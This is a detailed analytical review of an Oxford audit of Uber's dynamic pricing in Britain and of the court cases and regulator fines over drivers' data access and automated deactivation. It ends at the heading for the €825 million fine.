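The data support the first half of this claim better than the second. The researchers grouped trips by the share of the fare Uber kept, then compared the average fare and driver's pay per minute in each group. Where Uber's cut was larger, fares were higher and drivers earned less. But this pattern could appear even if Uber ignored the fare when setting drivers' pay. Suppose passengers pay either £1 or £1.50 a minute, drivers earn either 70p or 90p, and all four combinations are equally common. Uber's cut is largest, at 53%, on trips with a high fare and low pay, and smallest, at 10%, on trips with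 a low fare and high pay. This is the same pattern, even though drivers average 80p a minute at both fares.

In this example, Uber takes an average of 47% from the expensive trips and 20% from the cheaper ones, but a driver loses nothing by accepting the expensive trips. To show that drivers earn less on more expensive trips, the researchers would need to group the trips by fare.

#### Uber's surplus per hour

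The researchers also calculated what they call Uber's surplus, the money left from an hour of trips after paying the driver. This isn't profit, because Uber still has to cover staff, computing and other costs. The surplus rose by 38%, from £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Since the mean take rate had not risen, Binns and colleagues attribute the increase to Uber's larger cut of high fares.

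If the figures are in cash terms, an earlier commission rise and inflation could account for nearly all of the 38% increase in the surplus. In the drivers' files, Uber's commission was 20% until 2021 and 25% afterwards, so the earlier period includes a year at the lower rate. Had Uber taken 25% throughout, the starting figure would have been roughly £9.30, assuming that fares and trips were spread evenly over the period. The researchers also do not say they adjusted the surplus for inflation. The RPI rose by about a quarter between the two periods, which would lift £9.30 to about £11.70. The 38% is therefore poor evidence that dynamic pricing let Uber take more from each hour of work.

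### The 114 drivers

The audit's best evidence on pay comes from the 114 drivers who had data for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. The researchers tracked the same people because a sample's average pay can change when different people are driving, even if nobody's own pay has changed. These drivers' average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. After dynamic pricing, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

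The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but its printed figures show a smaller one. The 114 drivers lost £1.45 an hour, or 8%, while the full sample lost £3.14, or 14%. The most likely explanation is that only the full-sample figures are adjusted for inflation, since Binns and colleagues label only those as adjusted. The RPI was about 9% higher in the second year than in the first, so the 114 drivers' first-year pay of £18.52 an hour was worth about £20.20 in second-year money. On that basis, their pay fell by 15%, slightly more than the full sample's, and the paper's statement is correct.

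If so, the usual summary of this result understates the drivers' losses, because some of the 21 "winners" may have received cash pay rises smaller than inflation. The researchers also note that drivers who joined after dynamic pricing began earned more per hour than existing drivers, so including them raises the full sample's average.

The researchers plotted separate lines for the 93 drivers whose pay fell and the 21 whose pay rose. The two groups earned similar amounts before the change and then diverged, although the gap narrowed towards the end of 2024. The divergence proves little, since sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell will produce two lines that move apart. The number of drivers in each group is more informative, because random changes in pay would not normally leave four drivers worse off for each one better off.

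The researchers found no clear difference in hours worked or years of experience between the 21 drivers who earned the same or more and the other drivers. TaxiPoint's report that the better-off were mainly newer or part-time drivers therefore does not fit this group, though it may describe drivers who joined later. The 21 had slightly more trips with a take rate of around 24% and tended to accept a slightly larger proportion of offers.

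The link between acceptance and pay fits the suspicion, voiced at the workshop, that the app favours drivers who accept more offers. But these drivers also spend less time waiting for the next offer, which alone could raise their hourly pay.

### Could drivers predict their pay?

Drivers complained that under dynamic pricing they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a linear regression on one year's trips and applied it to another year's. The regression predicted pay from a weighted sum of more than 60 variables, including distance, duration, time of day and whether the trip involved an airport.

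Binns and colleagues scored the predictions with R-squared, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The formula trained on trips in 2021 scored 0.84 on trips in 2022. But the one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, which means its squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. The one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' old knowledge much less useful, but that drivers might gradually learn the new pattern.

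The full results make this conclusion doubtful.

| Year used for training | Score on 2023 trips | Score on 2024 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | – | 0.89 |

The formula trained on 2019 data predicted 2024 almost as well as the one trained on 2023 data, although the researchers write that formulas trained on data from before 2022 consistently did badly on 2023 and 2024. Uber had replaced its pay system between 2019 and 2024. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, the 2019 formula should have failed in 2024 as well.

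Something peculiar to the 2022 and 2023 records may have distorted the formulas. With 60 variables, a single column that changes meaning can produce absurd predictions. Uber's fare column changed in February 2022 and changed back a year later, though it is only a guess that this caused the problem. The researchers also tested a version trained on all the earlier years pooled together. With data up to 2022, it scored about −3.1 for both 2023 and 2024, which looks better for their conclusion. But with data only up to 2017, it scored 0.69 and 0.68, so the formula somehow did better with five fewer years of data.

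Long trips pay much more than short ones under almost any system, so a formula based on distance and duration will score well even if similar trips pay noticeably different amounts. The good scores therefore don't show that drivers can predict their pay, either. A more direct test would compare pay for near-identical trips before and after the change. Until someone does that, the drivers' complaint remains plausible, but the scores do little to confirm it.

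### Did dynamic pricing cause the fall in pay?

Binns and colleagues attribute the new variation in take rates directly to dynamic pricing, since a fixed commission cannot vary. But they say their study design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own behaviour may have changed at the same time. The University of Oxford omitted this caveat from its news release and told reporters that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings.

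The audit has no control group of drivers who worked through the same months under the old pay system, so it can't show how much pay would have fallen anyway. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in different regions at different times, finishing by summer 2023. In principle, the researchers could have compared regions that already had it with regions still waiting, but Uber never published the dates for each region in Britain. Kala (2025) uses this kind of comparison, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, to study Uber's algorithmic pay. Kala also tests whether the effect on earnings depends on how often drivers reject offers, which would help to settle the question about acceptance rates.

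The uncertain dates affect the simpler comparison too. Variable commission may have begun in parts of the UK before February 2023, so the "before" year may include some trips under the new system. Some drivers outside London were probably still on the old system for part of the "after" year. If dynamic pricing does cut pay, this overlap would make the cut look smaller than it was.

More drivers on the road could explain much of the fall. Most of the lost pay came from longer waits, which grow when driver numbers rise faster than passenger numbers. One driver at the workshop recalled that passengers used to struggle to get a car and now got one easily. If drivers were scarce in 2022, that year was unusually good for them, and comparing later pay with it makes the fall look larger than it would against a typical year. Uber is partly responsible for the number of drivers, since it decides how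 many to take on. But going back to paying by the mile and minute would not necessarily help drivers harmed by over-recruitment.

Drivers could work for Bolt or another rival while logged in to Uber, so some of their waiting time may not have been idle. The audit counts any such time as standby, so the figures of £15.98 and £19.06 understate what those drivers earned in total. If more drivers began using several apps after 2022, the audit would record this as longer waits and lower hourly pay.

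The drivers were also volunteers, and made up about 0.25% of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. The researchers acknowledge that people who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. The audit also used only data that Uber sent between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pricing had begun, so drivers whose pay had just fallen had an extra reason to volunteer. However, the group of 114 included only drivers who kept working for the whole period, so it left out anyone who quit because of low pay.

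Binns and colleagues found their sample broadly similar in age and sex to the drivers in other sources, if slightly younger. In the audit, 58% of drivers were under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study that drew on Uber's own records. The difference was larger for London private hire drivers as a whole, of whom only 32% were under 40. Drivers with a grievance could still be overrepresented even if the ages matched.

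### Uber's reply

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the audit's figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* does not identify which claims. Uber said drivers see what a trip will pay before accepting it and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. It added that its average share had "remained stable for several years" but could vary from week to week and between drivers.

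The audit found a mean take rate of 25% both before and after dynamic pricing, which matches Uber's account of the average. The University and the BBC both reported that Uber's commission rose from 25% to 29%, but neither explained that the second figure was a median, so readers could easily think that either Uber or the audit must be wrong. Uber's reply does not refute the finding about individual trips, and the 3% to 49% range in its 2026 contracts confirms that its share can vary widely.

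Uber also pointed out that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same months of 2024 (TaxiPoint). This doesn't contradict the audit, because total earnings can rise when there are more drivers or they work longer hours, even if each driver earns less per hour.

In another statement, Uber told TaxiPoint that drivers earned more than £30 an hour on average. This is close to the audit's £29.46, so Uber was presumably leaving out standby time. Uber also said that drivers regularly earn on other apps between Uber trips. That is a fair objection to treating all standby time as unpaid, but Uber gave no figure for how much of that time drivers spend working on other apps. The audit's finding that drivers earned much less than £30 per logged-in hour therefore stands, at least for drivers who use only Uber.

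Some of the claims made alongside the audit have less support. Worker Info Exchange estimated that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025, TaxiPoint reported. The group based this on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30%, but the audit found a mean commission of 25% in Britain. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that the group has since commissioned separate loss estimates from the consultancy Oxera for its lawsuit.

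Newer data may weaken Uber's defence of its average take rate. In July 2026 Worker Info Exchange published figures for 23 Newcastle drivers and more than 420,000 trips. Uber's average take rate from these drivers rose from 25.2% in 2024 to 30.1% in 2025, while their real earnings fell by 6.4% (TaxiPoint's *Uber passengers urged to ‘Compare the Fare’*). In Liverpool the group found that the take rate rose from 25.6% to 30.4% and real hourly pay fell by 7.7% (TaxiPoint's *Uber commission rises nearly 5% in one year period*).

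The 2024 figures match the audit's mean, which suggests the methods are similar. But the group of 23 drivers is very small and unusually busy, with more than 18,000 trips each over four years. Worker Info Exchange was also recruiting drivers for its lawsuit when it released the results.

Uber said in September 2026 that the percentage it keeps "has remained relatively flat", and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips (Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). The audit found trips on which Uber lost money, which is consistent with its claim about unattractive trips. But the audit also found that Uber's share rose by almost five percentage points in a year. That is hard to reconcile with a flat percentage, unless the audited drivers are unusual or Uber's deductions for promotions and fees have grown enough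 to offset the rise.

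## What have courts given drivers on data access and automated dismissal?

Judges in Amsterdam have ordered Uber and a smaller rival, Ola, to give drivers their data in a usable form and to explain the software that allocates trips, sets prices, rates drivers and flags suspected fraud. The orders covered about a dozen drivers. Six months later, Uber had still not properly explained to two of them why it had closed their accounts. Drivers have found it harder to use evidence about algorithms to prove that a company discriminated against them or employed them.

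### The first rulings, in March 2021

Four British drivers filed a case against Uber in July 2020. By the time the Amsterdam District Court ruled, it had become three cases, all brought by ADCU members with help from Worker Info Exchange. In one, drivers sought data and explanations from Uber. In another, they sought the same from Ola, a Bangalore-based company whose app British drivers also used. In the third, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts over alleged fraud.

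To get an explanation of an algorithm as well as their data, the drivers had to show that the decision was solely automated and that it affected them significantly. Most of their requests failed on one point or the other.

The District Court rejected drivers' claims about Uber's automated trip allocation because it found that the system influenced them, but not significantly, according to the law firm De Clercq. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the court took the same view of Ola's trip allocation and its system for detecting irregularities.

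Ola's software docked drivers' pay for rides it flagged as invalid, which affected their rights under the contract. The court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria for these deductions and the part each played, so that they could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believe that no court in Europe had previously recognised such a right to an explanation.

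Ola also had to disclose the personal data behind its fraud score and earnings profile, and anonymised passenger ratings. It did not have to supply data in the format the drivers wanted, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

The dismissed drivers lost their challenge to automated dismissal because the court accepted that humans were involved. Uber said that two employees on a specialist risk team had to agree before it closed an account. Gellert and colleagues note that the drivers had not contested this, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. Two of the four drivers still won access to the personal data behind the decision, because Uber had never told them what they were accused of doing (WageIndicator, *March 2021*).

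Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the District Court also rejected the argument that drivers abuse their access rights if they use them to build a data trust, a pooled store of workers' data. If the court had accepted that argument, companies could have resisted the kind of mass request that later supplied data for the Oxford audit. ADCU and Worker Info Exchange were unhappy that the rulings required drivers to prove a decision was automated before they could ask how it worked, when only the company knew whether it was automated.

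### Why Uber's human review did not count

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three cases on 4 April 2023, mostly in the drivers' favour. Dutch legal scholars cite the dismissal case as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, the Uber data case as 796 and the Ola case as 804. (WageIndicator's summaries have the first two numbers the other way round.)

In the dismissal case, the four drivers again asked for an explanation of the decisions to close their accounts, and three won. Uber said a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. It said two members of its risk team in Kraków then had to consider other facts, following internal protocols, before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

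The District Court had accepted much the same account, but the Court of Appeal required Uber to give fuller reasons for denying that the decisions were solely automated. The Leiden law professor Zwenne (2024) shows in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* that the court did so because Uber held most of the relevant information. The drivers still had to show that the decisions were solely automated.

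Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. It also had not contacted the three drivers to hear their side. The court had no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). It concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

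The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court found that the interview made real human involvement plausible, so it did not order Uber to explain the software to him.

The judges ruled that a company has to provide evidence that a two-person review was meaningful, and Uber had little. They did not rule that such a review can never be meaningful. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The second point is fair, because Uber may have changed its procedures since, and a driver dismissed today would have to argue the facts afresh.

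The fourth driver's defeat also exposes a gap in the law. Article 15 of the GDPR grants information about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22" and, "at least in those cases", about its logic. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read this as limited to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, argues that the wording could equally cover decisions in which software plays a crucial part but a person has the final say. Austria's data protection authority had taken that broader view in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company that interviews a driver before dismissing them can avoid explaining the algorithm that prompted the interview. The driver gets a hearing but may go into it without knowing why the software flagged them.

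### Pay, work allocation, ratings and fraud scores

In the Uber data case, six drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices through its upfront pricing system and calculated their average ratings. The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain all three.

The main dispute here was whether the decisions affected drivers enough. On pricing, the court looked at the system "taken as a whole" rather than at single trips. Uber applied it to every passenger, so a driver faced a series of decisions that together determined their income. For example, if the system underpaid a driver by 50p per trip, a driver who did 6,000 trips a year would lose £3,000.

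The drivers had asked about upfront pricing, although TaxiPoint describes this as a ruling on dynamic pricing. The reasoning seems to apply at least as well to dynamic pricing, which is just as automatic. The judges ordered Uber to explain a pricing system. They were not deciding whether dynamic pricing is lawful, and they did not order Uber to stop using a pricing system. Worker Info Exchange's sister foundation is asking for an order to stop in its 2026 collective action.

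Uber argued that passengers rate drivers and that it only averages the scores. The court replied that, under Uber's privacy statement, a low average could be grounds for deactivation. The average could therefore affect a driver considerably, even if only indirectly (Zwenne). TaxiPoint reports that Uber also had to disclose internal profiles of drivers and the performance tags attached to them.

The drivers also won on format. Uber had sent some of the information as PDFs, which the court did not accept as "structured, common, and machine-readable". The court gave Uber a month from service of the order to comply, with a penalty if it failed (WageIndicator's *April 2023* on the data case). The format matters because a data group can't easily combine thousands of trips from several hundred drivers if each set arrives as a PDF.

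The three drivers in the Ola case won explanations of its fraud probability score, its earnings profile and its allocation of trips. They also won on format, a point they had lost in 2021 (WageIndicator's *April 2023* on Ola). The fraud score classified a driver as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The Court of Appeal treated the score itself as the decision, rather than as a signal for a later one, because it determined whether Ola took further action against the driver. The score was also a serious accusation, which could lead to a report to the licensing authority and the loss of the driver's taxi licence.

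Eight months later the EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The Ola case differs in that Ola both calculated the score and acted on it. But the SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for any company to avoid Article 22 by describing a decisive score as mere preparation for a decision.

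### Why trade secrets did not justify silence

Uber said it kept its fraud rules secret because drivers who knew them could get round them and competitors could copy them. Both concerns are reasonable. For example, a rule that flags a certain pattern of cancelled trips would be less useful once drivers knew the pattern.

The Court of Appeal rejected Uber's secrecy argument because the company had used it to withhold everything. According to BDK Advokati, the judges noted that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others limits a person's right to a copy of their data but does not cover information about automated decisions. Dutch law allows a company to refuse access to protect others' rights, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A total refusal did not meet that test, because Uber and Ola could have given a partial explanation without revealing their secrets (Metikoš).

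The court also indicated that a company must tell drivers which factors went into a decision and how much weight each carried "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. In a hypothetical case, Uber might tell a driver that the software had flagged a mismatch between their phone's location and the route, and an unusual number of cancelled trips, and that the mismatch had counted for more. The driver could then produce evidence that the phone had been faulty. Uber would not have to hand over its code or the exact threshold.

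Some legal scholars had argued that Article 15 only requires a general description of a system, given before the system makes any decision. Metikoš thinks the Amsterdam judges went further and required an explanation of the decision itself.

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered the right to an explanation of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For a driver, that could mean learning that the software raised an alarm over fourteen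 cancelled trips but would not have done so over five.

The EU court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to the data regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. Uber could therefore still keep some details from drivers, but it could no longer decide alone which ones. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU, but not in Britain. It concerned decisions made solely by automated means, so it left open whether someone in the fourth driver's position should also get an explanation.

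### Did Uber comply?

Uber did not give the dismissed drivers everything the Court of Appeal had ordered. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber owed two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. Dutch courts use such penalties to put pressure on a party that disobeys an order. The money goes to the opposing party, although some reports implied that it was a fine paid to the state.

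According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber responded to the appeal ruling by sending more information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. In court it argued again that the decisions had not been automated, and that further disclosure would endanger its security and trade secrets. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, refused to let Uber reopen a question it had lost on appeal.

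She wrote that Uber "may" be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model, but she made no finding that it was. She also refused to cap the penalties, because an uncapped sum could give Uber enough reason to comply.

The court found Uber's explanation to another driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). ADCU left this out of its announcement. The finding suggests that Uber could explain a dismissal to a court's satisfaction without giving up its fraud controls.

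Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, lists no development after the penalty ruling in its public record of the case, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Neither side seems to have announced whether Uber paid, appealed or eventually gave the two drivers their explanations. If Uber had refused to comply for a full year, the penalty would have reached €1.46 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

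### The six drivers who won by default

Another Amsterdam case appeared to give drivers much more. The District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and compensate them, after finding that it had dismissed them by solely automated means. The judgment dates from 24 February 2021 (Zwenne 2022), but it made the news only in mid-April, a month after the same court had ruled the other way in the four dismissed drivers' case.

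Uber had failed to contest the six drivers' claim, so the court gave a default judgment, as Hills (2021) explained in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*. The judges had not changed their minds; in a default judgment, a court largely accepts the claimant's version of events because nobody has disputed it. The judgment is therefore little evidence of whether Uber's review was meaningful, and it would have had little value as a precedent even if Uber had accepted it.

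International Employment Lawyer reported that Uber would contest the judgment, in a case that ADCU and Worker Info Exchange had brought for five British drivers and one Dutch driver. No outcome of that challenge appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the six drivers got their jobs back.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang and the failed selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, used discrimination law instead. Uber Eats required couriers to take selfies, which Microsoft's facial-recognition software compared with the photo on their account. The app repeatedly asked Manjang for new selfies, and in 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between the pictures.

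Manjang took Uber to an employment tribunal for race discrimination, with backing from ADCU and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. The commission was concerned that Uber had not told him his account was at risk, or given him an effective way to challenge the technology. Uber tried and failed to have the claim struck out before a full hearing.

The evidence about Manjang himself, mainly his selfies and his messages from Uber, could show that the company had repeatedly failed to recognise him. To prove indirect discrimination, he also had to show that the checks put Black couriers in general at a disadvantage. Critics of the checks often pointed to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that Microsoft's software misjudged the gender of about 21% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. That was good reason for suspicion,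 but guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching two photos, and the error rate for darker-skinned men was only 6%. Failure rates for Uber's own couriers, broken down by race, would have been far better evidence, and Uber was the obvious source for them.

The case never reached a full hearing. In March 2024 the commission announced that Uber had settled for an undisclosed sum. By then Manjang had got his account back and was working for Uber Eats again. Uber said its checks included robust human review, and denied that automated facial verification was the reason he had temporarily lost access.

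The settlement was a sensible result for Manjang, who got money without the risk of losing at trial. It helped other couriers less because no tribunal ruled on whether the software was less accurate for Black couriers, whether the human review worked, or whether the checks were a justified way to stop people sharing accounts. A courier who fails the same check can cite the case as a warning to Uber, but not as a precedent.

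### Algorithmic control as proof of employment

The drivers who went to court in Amsterdam in 2020 had hoped to use Uber's algorithms to prove that they were employees. A Dutch union, FNV, soon had some success with that argument, without relying on access requests. It asked the courts to rule that Uber drivers were employees under the Dutch taxi industry's collective agreement, which sets minimum pay and conditions.

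The Amsterdam District Court agreed on 13 September 2021. The official summary of *ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:5029* (2021) refers to "modern employer authority", the idea that a company can exercise an employer's control through an app instead of a supervisor. Eurofound says the court's reasons included algorithmic management, the disciplining effect of ratings, and Uber's power to set working conditions on its own. The judges also compared the case with *Uber v Aslam*, in which the UK Supreme Court had relied on similar facts.

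Uber appealed, with support from some of its drivers, who said they were independent entrepreneurs. In 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court clarified that judges in such disputes must weigh all the circumstances. No single factor takes precedence, and a worker's entrepreneurship counts fully.

On 27 January 2026 the Court of Appeal applied this test and found that the drivers before it did not have employment contracts. According to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), the court reasoned that these drivers had invested in their own cars, chose their own hours, could turn down trips and bore financial risks. Many also used several apps. The court declined to rule for all Uber drivers at once, because others' circumstances might make them employees.

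The lawyers Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*, describe the result as a ruling that Uber drivers are independent contractors. That fits the drivers whose circumstances the court examined, but it is too broad as a description of all drivers on the app.

The two courts reached different results largely because they gave different weight to the app's control over drivers and to each driver's circumstances. Uber's software controls all its drivers in much the same way, so a court that focuses on the software can reach one answer for all of them. Drivers differ much more in their investments and other work. One may own two cars and take bookings from several companies, while another rents a car and depends on Uber for every fare.

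This limits what unions can achieve in court with an audit of the algorithm. An audit can help to show how much control Uber has over its drivers, but a judge applying the Dutch test also needs to know how each driver runs their business. Uber's records may even help the company on that point. A file showing that a driver worked irregular hours and declined half of all offers is evidence of independence, even if it also shows that Uber's software set the pay for every trip.

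## What happens when drivers take their complaints to a data regulator?

Drivers who think an app has broken data protection law can complain to a data regulator instead of suing. Complaining is free. The regulator pays for the investigation, can demand answers from the company, and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. But the regulator decides what to investigate and when. The state keeps any fine, so drivers who want compensation still have to go to court.

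A complaint by French drivers in 2020 has led the Dutch regulator to fine Uber three times, for a total of almost €1.125 billion. Uber is contesting the fines. The Italian regulator has twice fined Foodinho, the courier company of the delivery app Glovo, in cases it opened itself.

### How a French complaint reached the Dutch regulator

Brahim Ben Ali, from the outskirts of Lille, told his story in Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland* (2026). He drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019, sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week and, by his own account, made less than €6 an hour. To find out why other drivers earned more, he asked Uber for all the data it held on him, but the company refused or sent only part of it. After he and his union organised protests across France in 2019, Uber disconnected him without explanation. He suspected that an algorithm had made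 the decision and turned to CNIL, the French data regulator, to prove it.

Ben Ali's union then worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps app workers use their data rights. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the association helped French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, filed the formal complaint with CNIL on 12 June 2020. The LDH represented 21 drivers at first and 172 in the end.

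Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the GDPR required the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to lead the investigation. CNIL forwarded the complaint, helped analyse the evidence and examined the draft decisions. By 2021 the complaint covered drivers' access to information, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automatic deactivation. The Dutch regulator ruled on these one at a time.

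| Decision | Fine | Breach | Period of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Making drivers' data hard to request and read, and giving incomplete privacy information | 2018–2022 |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards | August 2021–November 2023 |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Deactivating drivers automatically and telling them too little about it | 2018–2022 |

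The regulator took more than six years to rule on the issue that led Ben Ali to complain. The dismissed drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam chose which issue to take to court, and it took less than three years for three of them to get a court order for an explanation.

### The €10 million fine over access to data

The fine over access concerned how hard it was for drivers to request their data, a problem familiar to people who have tried to pool it. To make a request through the app, a driver had to open the menu, then "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", and go through two more screens before logging in to reach the form. Uber argued that an average driver could find the form easily, even if it took six clicks. In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected to the combination of many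 steps and unhelpful labels, since few people would look for a privacy form under "Legal concerns".

Drivers who got through received CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. French and Dutch computers often treat the comma as a decimal sign, so a spreadsheet program may show each trip as one long string of dates and numbers. Uber replied that CSV files, unlike PDFs, allow further analysis, and that drivers could look up how to open them. The regulator did not object to the format but said Uber should have explained how to display the files as tables.

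Uber also supplied a 26-page guide to the columns, but only in English. Uber said French drivers could be expected to understand it because their licensing exam tests basic English. The regulator pointed out that candidates could pass with only four correct answers out of 20 in English if they did well enough in other subjects. Even those who reached the required level could be expected to read a menu or a timetable, but not a guide to telematics data.

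Uber also did not properly explain in its privacy statement how long it kept data or which countries it sent data to, and it did not expressly mention the right to data portability, which lets people take their data elsewhere.

The regulator rated all these breaches as low in seriousness. Uber had given drivers some of the required information, many could open the files, and there was no sign of substantial harm. The regulator fined Uber €5 million for the obstacles to access and €5 million for the privacy statement, each 0.42% of the legal maximum. About 120,000 Uber drivers were active in Europe at the time, so the fines came to roughly €83 per driver.

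The drivers' own evidence mattered more here than in the later decisions. The regulator examined files that Uber had sent to the complainants and saw the problem with the commas directly. Its staff also checked the app's menus and successive versions of the privacy statement. The regulator dropped two further alleged breaches of the right of access that its own investigators had reported, because the evidence was weak.

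Uber fixed several of the problems before the fine. It introduced a "Privacy Center" with a clearer route to the form in February 2022, offered the guide in several languages from June 2022, and named the right to data portability that November. It made these changes after the complaint and during the regulator's inquiry, which probably encouraged them, although Uber may have planned some anyway. A readable guide and a form they can find help drivers and data groups more than a fine paid to the Dutch state.

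Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chairman, said that without knowing how a company handles your data, "you can't determine whether you are being put at a disadvantage" (Dutch News, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €10m over drivers rights*, 2024).

### The €290 million fine over data sent to America

In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that many companies used to send personal data to the United States. They could still use standard contractual clauses, a set of data protection terms approved by the European Commission, if they added enough safeguards. That September, LDH added to its complaint, questioning the legal basis for Uber's transfers.

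According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), the breach that led to the fine began later, on 6 August 2021, when Uber deleted the standard clauses from the agreement between its Dutch and American companies. Uber disclosed the deletion three days later in its answers to the regulator's questions. The breach ended on 27 November 2023, when Uber joined a new EU–US data protection scheme.

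The drivers had raised the issue of transfers with the regulator, but they could not have supplied evidence of something that happened ten months after their complaint. The regulator discovered it by using its power to demand information. That power is a clear advantage over a data access request, which would have given a driver their own records but not a contract between two Uber companies.

Uber argued that it had not transferred any data, because drivers sent their details to America themselves when they typed them into an app that ran on American servers. It said it had removed the clauses in good faith, because the Commission had indicated that a new version was not meant for recipients already subject to the GDPR. The GDPR does not define a transfer, and European regulators adopted their definition only in February 2023.

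That argument about the law's uncertainty is reasonable, but it does not fully excuse Uber. The company had removed an existing protection without replacing it, and it kept sending data for nine months after the regulators published their definition. The regulator also rejected Uber's claim that it had to process data centrally in America to provide its service, noting that Uber had cited speed and efficiency as reasons for the arrangement.

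The regulator rated this breach as highly serious. The data included drivers' locations and identity documents and, in some countries, criminal and health records. The regulator also considered drivers' dependence on Uber, quoting the company's statement that they relied on income from the app for their daily living. For a breach this serious, the guidelines allowed a starting figure between €274 million and €1.37 billion. The regulator chose €290 million, near the bottom of the range, partly because the breach had ended.

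This fine was 29 times the one over access, although the transfers affected drivers' everyday work much less. Drivers may still benefit indirectly, because the 2026 collective action against Uber relies on the finding.

Uber called the decision "flawed and unjustified" and said it would appeal (Pinsent Masons, 2024). The appeal could take four years, according to Privacy International's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million*. Under Dutch law an objection suspends the fine, and the regulator said it would not collect the money until any legal proceedings had ended.

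### The €825 million fine over automatic deactivation

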